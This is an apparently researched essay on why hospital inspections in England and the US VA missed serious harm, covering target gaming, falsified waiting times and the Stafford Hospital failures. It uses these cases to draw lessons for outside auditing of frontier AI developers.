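# Why hospital inspection missed serious harm, and what that implies for auditing AI developers

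## What inspectors do and what a clean report is worth

In a hospital inspection, an outside body judges whether a hospital meets required standards. Many countries have such a system, and some have several. Funders are more willing to pay hospitals that meet the standards, and patients, who can rarely check for themselves, are somewhat reassured by the result. Yet inspectors have more than once passed hospitals where patients were being seriously harmed, most notoriously Stafford Hospital in England. Governments and companies are now building a similar system of outside checks for developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence, and the long record of hospital inspection is worth studying first.

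### Inspection, accreditation, audit and rating

Writers use the terms for these checks loosely. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) adopts the widest definition, in which an external inspection is any arrangement, started and controlled by an outside body, for assessing a health-care organisation against external ideas or measures. The inspectors usually visit or review records, then judge whether the organisation meets the standards. Inspection normally has a basis in statute. *External assessment of health care* (Shaw, 2001) gives fire safety, radiation exposure and hygiene as typical subjects, and registration or a licence as the typical result.

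Accreditation is a formal pass from a recognised body. It began in American health care in 1919 as a voluntary scheme. Accreditors, as Shaw describes them, work to the best attainable standard and see themselves as colleagues helping a hospital improve, whereas statutory inspectors work to a minimum standard and can enforce it. By 2001, France, Italy and Scotland had made accreditation compulsory, and where a government or an insurer pays only accredited hospitals, it is voluntary in name only. A weakness of truly voluntary schemes, as Flodgren and colleagues point out, is that the organisations least willing to let outsiders in never apply.

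An audit starts from something the organisation has claimed. Suppose a hospital reports that its surgeons complete a safety checklist before 98% of operations. An auditor draws a sample of operations, looks for the checklists, and states whether the figure holds up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. (Doctors also speak of "clinical audit", in which a department checks its own work, often against standards of its own choosing. That is a different exercise.)

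A rating is a published summary grade, such as a number of stars or the word "good". In England a single grade has often covered an entire NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals. Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues (2016) observe in *Accounting for failure* that a grade for a whole trust is little help to a patient deciding where to have a hip replaced. A former health minister told them that the idea of a hospital as simply safe or unsafe "is just not real".

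### The English regulators

Much of the best evidence on failed inspection comes from England, where the regulators have changed often. Until the end of the 1990s, the National Health Service left the quality of care to doctors and their professional colleges. Parliament passed the Health Act 1999 in response to a scandal over high death rates among infant heart patients at the Bristol Royal Infirmary.

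That Act created the Commission for Health Improvement, whose teams of seconded NHS staff reviewed how each trust checked its own quality. The Healthcare Commission replaced it in 2004, with professional inspectors, stronger powers and the first statistical system for spotting hospitals with abnormal results. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over in April 2009. It also covered social care, and under it NHS trusts for the first time needed a licence to operate. A separate body, Monitor, regulated foundation trusts (NHS trusts with extra freedom over management and money) from 2004. It became part of a larger oversight body in 2016, according to the Health Foundation's *NHS Improvement*.

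The inspectorate's remit grew as one body replaced another, from about 500 organisations under the first commission to almost 50,000 under the CQC, according to Beaussier and colleagues. The CQC is now being rebuilt after three critical reviews of the methods it introduced in 2023, as described in *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025). In *The rise of regulation in the NHS*, Walshe (2002) identified many other bodies that also oversaw hospitals. Most were responsible for a single matter, such as medical training or health and safety, and they had few ways to share what they knew. He warned that several agencies might each have serious concerns about the same organisation without any of them seeing that it was failing.

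### What the hospital knows and the inspector does not

An inspected organisation nearly always knows more about its own failings than the inspector does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. The same problem arises throughout regulation. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Concluding Observations*, a text on utilities, says that the figures a company hands over show the regulator only as much as the company is willing to show. A regulator can demand more data, but will never have the staff to understand the business as its managers do.

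Inspectors can miss bad care because hospitals prepare for visits and because visits are short. One official described to Beaussier and colleagues "the Queen Mother approach", in which a hospital rolls out the red carpet and sends its less presentable people on leave for the day. Unannounced visits help with that, but they do little about the short time inspectors spend there. Another official remarked that an inspector who is present 1% of the time would need luck to see care that is bad only occasionally. If a ward gives dangerous care on one shift in twenty, an inspector who watches three randomly chosen shifts has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one bad shift, assuming staff behave as usual while being watched.

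Routine statistics cover every day of the year and ought to fill the gap, but hospitals produce most of them, and they typically arrive many months late. They also usually combine results for a whole trust, so good results in one department can hide bad results in another. Asking patients has limits too. One interviewee pointed out that the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of them, had been satisfied with their treatment.

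Walshe argued that regulators can never oversee more than a tiny share of what they regulate, so they should treat staff, patients and partner organisations as informants. This seems right, but it depends on insiders being willing to talk and someone outside being willing to listen.

### Missed harm and false alarms

An inspector can err by passing a seriously failing hospital (missed harm, or a false negative) or by condemning a sound one (a false alarm, or false positive). For a given quality of evidence, an inspector can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Beaussier and colleagues report that the CQC was short of money in its early years and so demanded very strong signs of trouble before sending inspectors in, and that it accepted weaker signs after the scandal at Stafford.

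What, then, is a pass worth? Take an invented country with 200 hospitals, of which 10 are seriously failing. Its inspectors catch 60% of the failing hospitals and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. On average the results come out like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously failing | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| All hospitals | 15.5 | 184.5 | 200 |

Before the inspection, a hospital picked at random had a 5% chance of being among the failing ones. Among the hospitals that passed, 4 in 184.5 are failing, or about 2.2%. A pass therefore cuts the risk by more than half, which is useful but far less assurance than most people would read into a clean report.

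Before inspection, the odds that a hospital is failing are 10 to 190, or about 0.053. A failing hospital passes 40% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. One pass lowers them to about 0.022.

Suppose a second team with the same skill inspects the hospitals that passed. If its errors are independent of the first team's, it catches on average 2.4 of the four failing hospitals that the first team missed. The odds that a hospital with two clean reports is failing shrink by the same factor as before, to about 0.009, which is a risk of about 0.9%. But if the first team missed those four because their managers had supplied misleading records, and the second team relies on the same records, it will pass the same four. The chance that a hospital with two clean reports is failing is then still about 2.2%, and a third or fourth report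 based on the same records would not lower it. The number of bodies that have approved a hospital is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless one also knows where each of them got its facts.

Only 6 of the 15.5 hospitals in the flagged column are really failing, about 39%, because sound hospitals are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The rarer serious failure is, the larger the share of flags that are false. A manager who protests that the inspectors are wrong will therefore be right more often than not, and an official who has seen several such protests borne out may come to discount the next alarm. Stricter inspection makes this problem worse. If the inspectors lowered their threshold until they caught 80% of failing hospitals but also flagged 20% of sound ones, the chance that a hospital that passed was failing would drop to 1.3%,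 but they would flag 46 hospitals to find 8 failing ones.

All these figures are made up, and no real regulator knows the most important one, the share of failing hospitals that inspectors catch. Measuring it would require a separate and better way to identify failing hospitals.

### Why AI companies are acquiring auditors

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, as well as companies that greatly extend the abilities of a model someone else trained.

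An AI developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and what its safety staff objected to. Outsiders mostly do not, and some of this information has to stay confidential because criminals could use it. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether its own product is safe to release while racing competitors to release it. Brundage and colleagues cite internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Customers, investors and insurers therefore want an assessment from someone who has inside access and no stake in the launch. Governments also want outside checks. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed, and rules adopted in 2026 will make some outside audits compulsory.

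Most outside assessment of AI currently relies on publicly available information and products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. A hospital would have similar influence if it chose the ward and date of its own inspection. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care. Still, the imbalance it describes between developers and assessors is hard to dispute.

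### Why famous scandals are a skewed sample

Evidence from scandals is biased towards cases that inspectors missed. In the invented country, inspectors caught six failing hospitals and missed four. The six get new managers, or an improvement plan and some bad local press. One or two of the four end in a public inquiry. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find that inspectors missed the harm every time, and may conclude that inspection never works, although it caught six of the ten failing hospitals.

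When inspectors do catch serious failures, the catch may be barely recorded. The Commission for Health Improvement found failures serious enough that a number of hospital chief executives resigned, and Beaussier and colleagues' history of the period covers this in half a sentence. Undiscovered harm creates a bias in the other direction, because it appears in no record. Scandals therefore cannot show how often inspection fails. They are good evidence of how a particular miss happened, because an inquiry can compel witnesses and read the files, and so examine events more closely than any routine study.

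Estimating how often inspection helps requires comparing inspected hospitals with uninspected ones, and such comparisons are scarce. In 2001, Shaw knew of no published controlled trial. Flodgren and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2015 and found two studies that met their criteria. One tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in all of England's acute hospital trusts. Infections seemed to be falling before the Healthcare Commission began its infection-control inspections, and the inspections did not speed the decline.

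The other study was a randomised trial in 20 public hospitals in South Africa. Over two years, the hospitals in the accreditation programme raised their average compliance with the accreditor's standards from 48% to 78%, while the comparison hospitals stayed at 43%. On eight separate indicators of care quality, the median gain was 2.4%, and only one of the eight pointed to better care in the inspected hospitals. The trial did not report how many patients died. Flodgren and colleagues rate the certainty of both studies as very low, so neither is strong evidence. Still, the South African result is a reason not to take a pass at face value, because the hospitals became much better at meeting the standards with little sign that their patients got better care.

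## Waiting-time targets and star ratings in England, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 the English government began publishing grades for its hospitals, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a low grade. Long waits for treatment had been a problem in the NHS for forty years, and ministers wanted to stop rewarding failing hospitals with extra money. Reported waits soon fell substantially. Researchers took much longer to work out how much of the fall was real and how it affected patients.

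### How the stars worked

The star rating scheme gave each trust it covered between zero and three stars a year. It covered acute hospitals from 2001, ambulance services from 2002 and every kind of NHS trust from 2003 until it ended in 2005. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, explain that a trust's stars depended mainly on a few "key targets", which for hospitals were mostly about waiting times. A longer list of less important measures, the "balanced scorecard", helped to separate two-star trusts from three-star ones. The formula for this was so complex that trusts struggled to see why their rating had changed.

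Hospitals had to get emergency patients treated and out of the department within four hours. They also had to ensure that nobody had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission by the end of March 2003, or more than nine months by March 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Under the 2004–05 rules, a service that reached between 65% and 74% got two penalty points, and one below 65% got six. Six points meant zero stars, so slipping from 65% to 64% on this one measure could give a service the lowest rating however well it did on the others.

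In the first year of star ratings, the health secretary called the 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, a newspaper with a circulation of over three million, named the heads of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Three-star trusts won public praise and "earned autonomy", which meant less central supervision.

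### What improved

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reproduces these figures from the National Audit Office, which also found signs that patients were more satisfied. Ambulance services improved as sharply, with only three meeting the eight-minute target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 meeting it in 2004–05.

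Wales is a useful comparison because it had the same kind of health service and its own waiting targets, but no star ratings. Welsh hospitals that missed a target were not publicly shamed, and people in the Welsh service felt that the system "rewarded failure". Officially, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission by the end of March 2003, compared with 16% of those on the list in Wales, 10% in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin, reviewing several studies of the period, report that waits in Wales and Scotland at first got worse while those in England fell. Ambulance response times also differed. England and Wales had both adopted the eight-minute target for 2001. English services met it on average from 2003, but Welsh services missed it, and the Welsh government lowered the share of calls they had to reach in that time to 65%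 in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

The effect of the star ratings is hard to isolate because England was also putting a lot of new money into its health service. One comparison of five countries attributes England's shorter waits to both the money and the targets, but another study found that overall funding did not explain the differences within the United Kingdom. English managers also faced both public shame and the threat of dismissal, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Still, the gap between England and its neighbours is large, and the star ratings are the most likely explanation for much of it.

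### Two assumptions behind the targets

Bevan and Hood argue that a government running hospitals by targets has to assume that the care it measures can represent care as a whole and that gaming will stay too rare to matter, and they doubt both assumptions.

On measurement, they borrow a distinction between dials and tin openers. A dial gives a reading one can act on. A tin opener, such as a hospital's crude death rate, gives a reason to look inside but settles nothing by itself. Much of what matters in a hospital has neither. The star ratings had something close to dials for waiting and very little for whether treatment worked. One study that Bevan and Hood cite compared stars with the quality of adult intensive care and found no relationship. The infant deaths at Bristol would not have cost that hospital a star. (Usage metrics in AI development raise the same difficulty.)

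Gaming means improving a measured result without improving what the measure is meant to track, or even while making it worse. Critics speak of a target culture when meeting targets displaces their purpose throughout an organisation. Bevan and Hood do not think most people in health care are cheats. Some are "saints", who report their own failures, as the heart and lung transplant unit at St George's in London did in 2000. "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news, but they do not fiddle the figures. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will game a target when they have the motive and the opportunity. A very few, such as the murderer Harold Shipman, want to hide what they are doing. High stakes are a problem because an honest manager looks worse than one who games the targets at an equally good hospital, and honest managers learn this over time.

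The authors take three kinds of gaming from the history of Soviet factories:

- **Ratchet effects.** If this year's result sets next year's target, success brings a harder target. A hospital that could cut its costs by 8% has good reason to stop at 3%. Bevan and Hood cite evidence of ratchet effects in health-care cost targets of the 1990s.
- **Threshold effects.** A fixed target gives nobody a reason to beat it. Ambulance services tended to reach 75% and go little further. Some allegedly got there by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where more calls lay within eight minutes, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.
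- **Output distortions.** Managers can hit a target by sacrificing something that nobody counts. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years 25 patients lost their vision as a consequence, and that is probably an undercount.

To meet the target of treating emergency patients within four hours, some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time, which kept those ambulances from other calls. A separate target required emergency patients to reach a hospital bed within 12 hours of being admitted, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Doctors also reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times.

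### The spike at eight minutes

Falsified records are easiest to see in the ambulance data. If a service records its response times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases. Some services instead recorded a cluster of calls at or just under eight minutes and a gap just after. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, tested the suspicious services by fitting a trend to the calls between seven and eight minutes and using it to predict the number between eight and nine. In most of the services with a marked break at eight minutes, the recorded number differed from the prediction by more than chance would plausibly explain. About a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" times in this way, mainly because staff felt pressure to write down the right answer.

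Bevan and Hamblin do not think the corrections explain away the improvement, because in the worst cases they added at most six percentage points, while performance had risen by as much as 20. That seems a fair argument about the corrections, but the six-point estimate leaves out two other problems. Each service decided for itself which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Services also started the clock at different moments. Nobody knows how much these differences affected the reported performance.

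The practice also continued after inspectors caught it. They had found Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders. Up to three years later, auditors discovered that its control room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the leadership had changed at least twice in between.

Emergency departments also reported better waiting times than their patients did. According to official figures, 96% of patients left the department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, a smaller improvement than the official figures showed.

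### Whether the four-hour target saved lives

A shorter wait could help patients by bringing treatment sooner, or harm them if doctors rushed. The best evidence on this comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023). The target applied to every hospital in England and no systematic records of waits existed from before it, so the study had no ordinary comparison group. It instead used the spike in patients leaving emergency departments just before the four-hour limit.

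Gruber and colleagues plotted how long patients stayed in 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A very large number left just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits that the target should not have affected, those under three hours or over about six hours and 40 minutes, and extended it across the waits in between. The curve is an estimate of how long people would have waited with no target. The difference between the curve and the actual waits shows how many patients left before four hours, rather than after, because of the target.

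The authors then applied the same approach to deaths. Patients who leave just before four hours are a mixture of those who would have left then anyway and those whom staff hurried, who are usually more complicated cases. The authors calculated the death rate expected from that mixture if hurrying made no difference, and compared it with the actual rate. The method assumes that the hurried patients resemble those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and predicted risk of death, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, hide some of the benefit of hurrying.

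Among patients whose waits the target affected, the average stay was 21 minutes shorter and the 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower. The one-year death rate was about 3% lower. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, apparently to end their recorded waits, since the extra admissions involved little further treatment. These admissions raised costs by about 5%. Shorter waits seem to explain the fall in deaths, because deaths fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not among those whose admissions rose most. The paper calls this part of the evidence suggestive. It also checks for false recording and concludes that hospitals miscoded fewer than 1% of waits.

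This is a surprisingly good result for a target that many doctors despised. However, the data come from years after the star ratings ended, when hospitals faced fines for missing a 95% target. The design also holds staffing and equipment constant and covers only emergency patients, so it would not detect harm to a patient on another ward whose nurse had gone to help in the emergency department.

Later studies mostly show that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) used such results to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the target. Australia also adopted a four-hour rule.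 A study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but, as Open Forum reports, could not determine whether fewer patients died.

### Phoenix, 2014

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days. The director of its Phoenix hospital made quicker access her "Wildly Important Goal", put up posters showing which clinics were meeting it, and claimed dramatic progress in her own appraisal. She received a pay rise and an $8,495 award, but the department later took both back. Part of the clinic doctors' pay also depended on the access figures.

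The VA Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 226 new patients and traced when each had first asked for an appointment for its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). It tested the director's other claims for its final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

| Measure at Phoenix | Reported | Found |
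|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a first primary care appointment | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, summer 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |

At least a quarter of the 226 had received some care from the hospital, for example in the emergency room, so they had not all gone untreated for 115 days.

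For an existing patient, a clerk would find the next free slot, leave the scheduling program, and go back in to enter that date as the one the patient had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. For a new patient, the recorded wait began only when a clerk booked an appointment or put the name on the official electronic list. Some clerks kept printouts of new patients' details in their desks for days or weeks, and that time was not counted. Investigators eventually found more than 3,500 waiting veterans who were not on the official list.

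A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died waiting. The VA Office of Inspector General did identify 40 who died while on the electronic waiting list. Its doctors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not say conclusively that delay had caused the deaths.

### Why good figures can blind an overseer

Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, an official at headquarters cannot tell from the report which of four things has happened. The hospital may be doing well all round, it may have neglected whatever isn't measured, it may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or it may have made the figures up.

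In the invented country described earlier, 10 of the 200 hospitals are seriously failing. Suppose that 90% of the sound hospitals report meeting the waiting target, and so do 80% of the failing ones, because their managers have learned how to report success. Of the 179 hospitals that report meeting it, eight are failing. That is 4.5%, hardly lower than the 5% for a hospital picked at random. An official who takes the reports at face value will still feel reassured, and under the star ratings would have rewarded those eight hospitals with less supervision if their other scores were good enough. Having the good figure would then be worse than having no figure, because inspectors would go to other hospitals instead.

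Nobody in England systematically checked the data that trusts reported. There were only occasional spot checks, and those at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three. Bevan and Hood call this lack of systematic checking the "audit hole", and note that a suspicious reader might think it suited a government that wanted success to announce.

Phoenix is the harder case because auditors had checked there, and checking data does little good if the people who receive the results would rather believe the original numbers. The VA Office of Inspector General had published 18 reports since 2005 on scheduling failures and long waits. The department disputed some of the findings and went on reporting high performance. In 2010 a senior official circulated a list of "gaming strategies" and explained how to spot them. One sign was a clinic that met its waiting standard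 although it had no free appointments for the next 30 days. In 2013 another official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules.

### The case for targets

Supporters of targets acknowledge the gaming. Bevan and Hamblin argue that governments had tried the gentler approach of giving professionals the facts and trusting them to improve, and that it rarely worked. Scotland published hospital outcomes for years in a form designed not to embarrass anyone, and hospital staff seldom used them. In an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, some had their results published widely, others received them privately and the rest got no report. The hospitals with public reports made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers were worried about reputation. They had not expected to lose patients to competitors, and the hospitals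 did not lose them.

On this view, people game any measure they take seriously, so checks against gaming should be designed in from the start. Patients also fared badly before the targets. A nurse quoted by Gruber and colleagues remembered people lying on trolleys for 12 hours, some still there when the next day's shift began. A supporter of the four-hour target quoted by Medical Xpress (2022) accepted that better measures might exist, but said that until patients trusted one, the target or something very close to it "must remain the gold standard".

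The mortality study strongly supports this argument, and abandoning targets because some managers cheated would probably have led to more deaths. But although the study supports targets for things that matter in themselves, such as prompt emergency care, it does not justify treating a good waiting time as evidence about the rest of the hospital.

Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. They suggest leaving hospitals uncertain about exactly what will be measured and when, having the data independently audited, and sending inspectors to visit, partly because staff often tell them about problems. But the system replacing star ratings in 2005 favoured hospitals' self-assessments and routine statistics over visits. Inspectors used this system to judge Stafford Hospital, where pressure to meet the four-hour target had damaged emergency care.

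## Stafford Hospital, 2005 to 2009

Between 2005 and 2008, staff at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands left patients lying for long periods in soiled sheets. Some patients could not reach their water, and others who could not feed themselves got no help at meals. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training decided how urgently new arrivals needed care. The barrister Robert Francis chaired two inquiries. The first heard, directly or indirectly, from 966 members of the public, and its 2010 report described the care. The second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), examined why the bodies overseeing the hospital had not stopped it.

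Many bodies oversaw the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital. A strategic health authority, the regional arm of the NHS, managed the trust's performance, and a primary care trust paid it to treat local people. The Healthcare Commission inspected and graded it. Monitor, which regulated foundation trusts, assessed whether it was fit to become one. Local councillors questioned its managers, and a patients' forum toured its wards. Francis primarily blamed the trust's board, but he also found that the overseers had received enough warnings to act much earlier.

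### Staff cuts and the four-hour target

In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, when NHS trusts on average were aiming for 5%. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found that the trust cut more than 150 posts to do this. The number of nurses fell significantly, though the trust already had comparatively few staff. Between 2005 and 2008 the trust also closed more than 100 beds, 18% of the total. It badly wanted foundation status, which required sound finances.

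The strategic health authority reviewed the savings plan. Its director of finance and performance expected any damage from deep cuts to show up in the performance figures. But the public inquiry found no evidence that anyone had assessed the clinical risks, and by then the authority was watching the trust less closely because the trust had finished the previous year in surplus. The director later accepted that it was strange for a hospital with a small deficit to get more scrutiny than one that balanced its books by making huge cuts.

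The emergency department still had to treat and move patients within four hours. Doctors left seriously ill patients so that they could treat people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff moved other patients to a side unit, which ended their recorded wait, although the unit had hardly any staff to monitor them. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the department, testified that colleagues regularly falsified waiting times, and that she had gone along with it when a patient had been treated and was only five or ten minutes over. Dr Turner, a trainee close to qualifying as a consultant, testified that managers threatened nurses with the sack almost daily over the four-hour target, and that nurses often left meetings about beds in tears.

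Gruber and colleagues' finding that the four-hour target saved lives does not contradict this, because they measured an average effect across many departments in later years. An understaffed department could still have met the target in ways that harmed its patients.

### Self-declared compliance

The Healthcare Commission replaced star ratings with the "annual health check", which it first applied to the year 2005–06. Each spring a trust's board declared whether the trust complied with each of the government's core standards. The board could answer only yes or no. Local bodies such as the patients' forum could comment, and the trust had to publish their comments unedited.

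The Commission's analysts then compared the declaration with other information. For 2006–07 they had more than 1,200 items from over 60 sources, and used them to estimate the risk that a trust had wrongly claimed compliance. Inspectors visited the 10% of trusts with the highest estimated risk and another 10% chosen at random. They normally checked five standards at each trust.

On visits, inspectors mostly examined paperwork. To check training, they asked for a programme and an attendance list, but they did not ask the nurses whether the training was any good. The Commission discouraged its assessors from going onto NHS wards, although it expected them to visit private hospital wards unannounced.

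The standards encouraged this. The Department of Health had written them, and many required a trust to have "systems in place" for something. Sir Ian Kennedy, the Commission's chairman, objected to the draft in 2004, arguing that what mattered was whether a hospital reduced the risk of infection, not whether it had a system for doing so. Lord Warner, the minister responsible, thought some attention to process was inevitable because good outcomes depend on it. They do, but a hospital can have the process and still have bad outcomes. Stafford's medical director later said that demonstrating a process had seemed to be enough.

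The government also had a reason to want a light system, because hospital chief executives had complained that the previous inspectorate came so often they had little time to prepare for anything else. The health check was popular with trusts. In a survey, 93% of those that responded thought it had a positive effect on patient care, though it relied heavily on what they reported about themselves. Inspectors visited 85 trusts to check their 2006–07 declarations and found that 17 had claimed too much. Four of those 17 had been chosen at random, so analysts had not identified them from the data.

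### How Stafford passed

| When | What the inspectorate recorded for the trust | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2004 | Three stars | Inspectors had published a highly critical review in January 2002 |
| July 2004 | No stars | Missed targets on waiting times and finance |
| 2005 | One star | Underachieved on cancer and finance |
| 2005–06 | "Fair" for quality of services, "fair" for use of resources | First year of self-declaration |
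| 2006–07 | Compliant on all five standards inspected | The trust had declared compliance with 41 of 44 |
| October 2008 | Nine out of nine for standards of care | The Commission's own investigators were already at work in the hospital |

After the trust lost its stars in 2004, the health authority briefed a minister, the chair resigned, and a new chief executive arrived the following year. But everyone treated the loss as a problem of management and money. The public inquiry found that nobody had considered that a trust with such failings might also be unsafe, and later overseers took the change of leadership as a reason for confidence.

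At first, the trust had little evidence to support its self-declarations. In October 2006 its internal auditors asked four directorates for the evidence behind that year's declaration and, after numerous attempts, got none. By May 2007 the auditors saw considerable progress in collecting evidence. Between those dates, the board changed its answer on whether clinicians kept their skills up to date from "not compliant" to "compliant". A manager at the Commission later agreed that the minutes did not make clear why.

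The Commission's analysts found that the trust performed about as expected on 903 indicators. It did worse than expected, or attracted a negative comment, on 77, and did better than expected on 61. The 77 included death rates in five groups of patients, which the analysts gave less weight because the figures dated from 2005–06. They also included patients' reports that doctors and nurses had not washed their hands.

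The Commission selected the trust for a visit, and two assessors from outside the area went there on 18 July 2007. To judge whether the wards were clean, they read some 24 documents, such as cleaning schedules, audits and contracts, but did not inspect the wards. They found the trust compliant on all five standards. Heather Wood, who led the Commission's investigation a year later, concluded that the trust had been in "chaos" at the time.

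One of the 24 documents was a letter from the Commission itself. In January 2007 the Commission had tried out a new hygiene inspection at the trust, which also consisted of reading documents and questioning managers. A Commission official then wrote to the chief executive that she was "impressed" with the trust's progress. The trust quoted her letter in its declaration that April, and the visit reassured a county scrutiny committee that had been worried about dirty wards. In July the assessors counted the visit and the letter as evidence of cleanliness. The primary care trust relied partly on the health check to judge the quality of the care it was buying. In the invented country described earlier, a second inspection added nothing if it used the same records as the first. Similarly, several apparently separate reassurances about hygiene at Stafford rested on one review of the trust's paperwork.

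### Warnings that did not reach the inspectors

Some of the worst evidence never left the trust. In August 2005 a psychologist from a neighbouring trust investigated two nurses' complaints about Ward 3. She found that staff had recorded medicines as given before giving them. The ward had also sent in only two of 53 possible returns on pressure ulcers. The trust's chair and acting chief executive read her report, but the board did not see it. The chair later told the inquiry that such matters were "operational".

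Helene Donnelly made a formal complaint in October 2007 that senior staff had asked her to lie about waiting times. The trust moved two nursing sisters out of the department, but later brought them back without formally deciding whether she was right. She went to her union, the Royal College of Nursing, and got the impression that she should avoid drawing attention to herself. She found a job elsewhere in June 2008. The trust told no outside body about her complaint, even when the Commission was investigating the department.

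In January 2007 the trust's medical director asked the Royal College of Surgeons, a professional body, to review the trust's surgery. The reviewers visited in June and delivered their report in October. They learned that colleagues widely regarded the department as dysfunctional, and that two surgeons on the same team seemed to have no working relationship. Many colleagues thought one of the surgeons made poor decisions and had a high complication rate, though the audits that the trust supplied had found nothing abnormal. Only the trust, the staff concerned and the college knew of the report, so the regulators were unaware of findings that would have worried any of them. There is a case for such secrecy, because a hospital that expects publication may not invite reviewers at all. The chair of the health authority made much the same argument about peer reviews.

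Other warnings did reach people outside the trust. In January 2006 a team of health professionals from the region reviewed the trust's care of critically ill children and found that it met only 51% of the relevant standards. For much of the day nobody in the emergency department had training in life support for children. The team had found similar gaps in 2003. The trust replied that it would include the training in the following year's plan, and the review's director thought that was enough. In December 2006 she wrote to a director at the health authority about her concerns, but he did not think he had read the review.

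In June 2006, a Commission assessor learned separately that only one person at the trust held an advanced qualification in life support for children. She was shocked and told her manager. The chief executive assured her that other staff had equivalent skills, and she knew of no child who had come to harm, so she decided she had no grounds to act. She did not know about the peer review, and later said she would have investigated further if she had.

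Gillian Astbury, who had diabetes, died at Stafford in April 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin. The trust's solicitor investigated and concluded that similar failures were happening regularly. The health authority had received an alert within days of her death. Its director of nursing got an email with a link to the details but did not open the link. The authority closed the case in March 2010 and first obtained the solicitor's report six months later.

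The Healthcare Commission ran the patient surveys, so it had the results. By its count, the trust was among the worst fifth in the country on 39 of 62 questions in the 2007 survey (the public inquiry counted 37 of 72). In 2006, only 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be treated there, compared with 42% of NHS staff nationally. Such answers were a few of the more than a thousand items in the health check. When the trust's board saw poor survey results, it asked for an action plan. Outside overseers tended to do the same, and few checked whether the trust had carried out its plans.

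### How Monitor came to approve the trust

In December 2005 a national assessment judged the trust at least two years from being ready for foundation status. Monitor examined the trust in 2007, looking mainly at its finances and governance. That October, Monitor's staff met the internal auditors and read their reports, including the one on the missing evidence, but were reassured by the progress made since.

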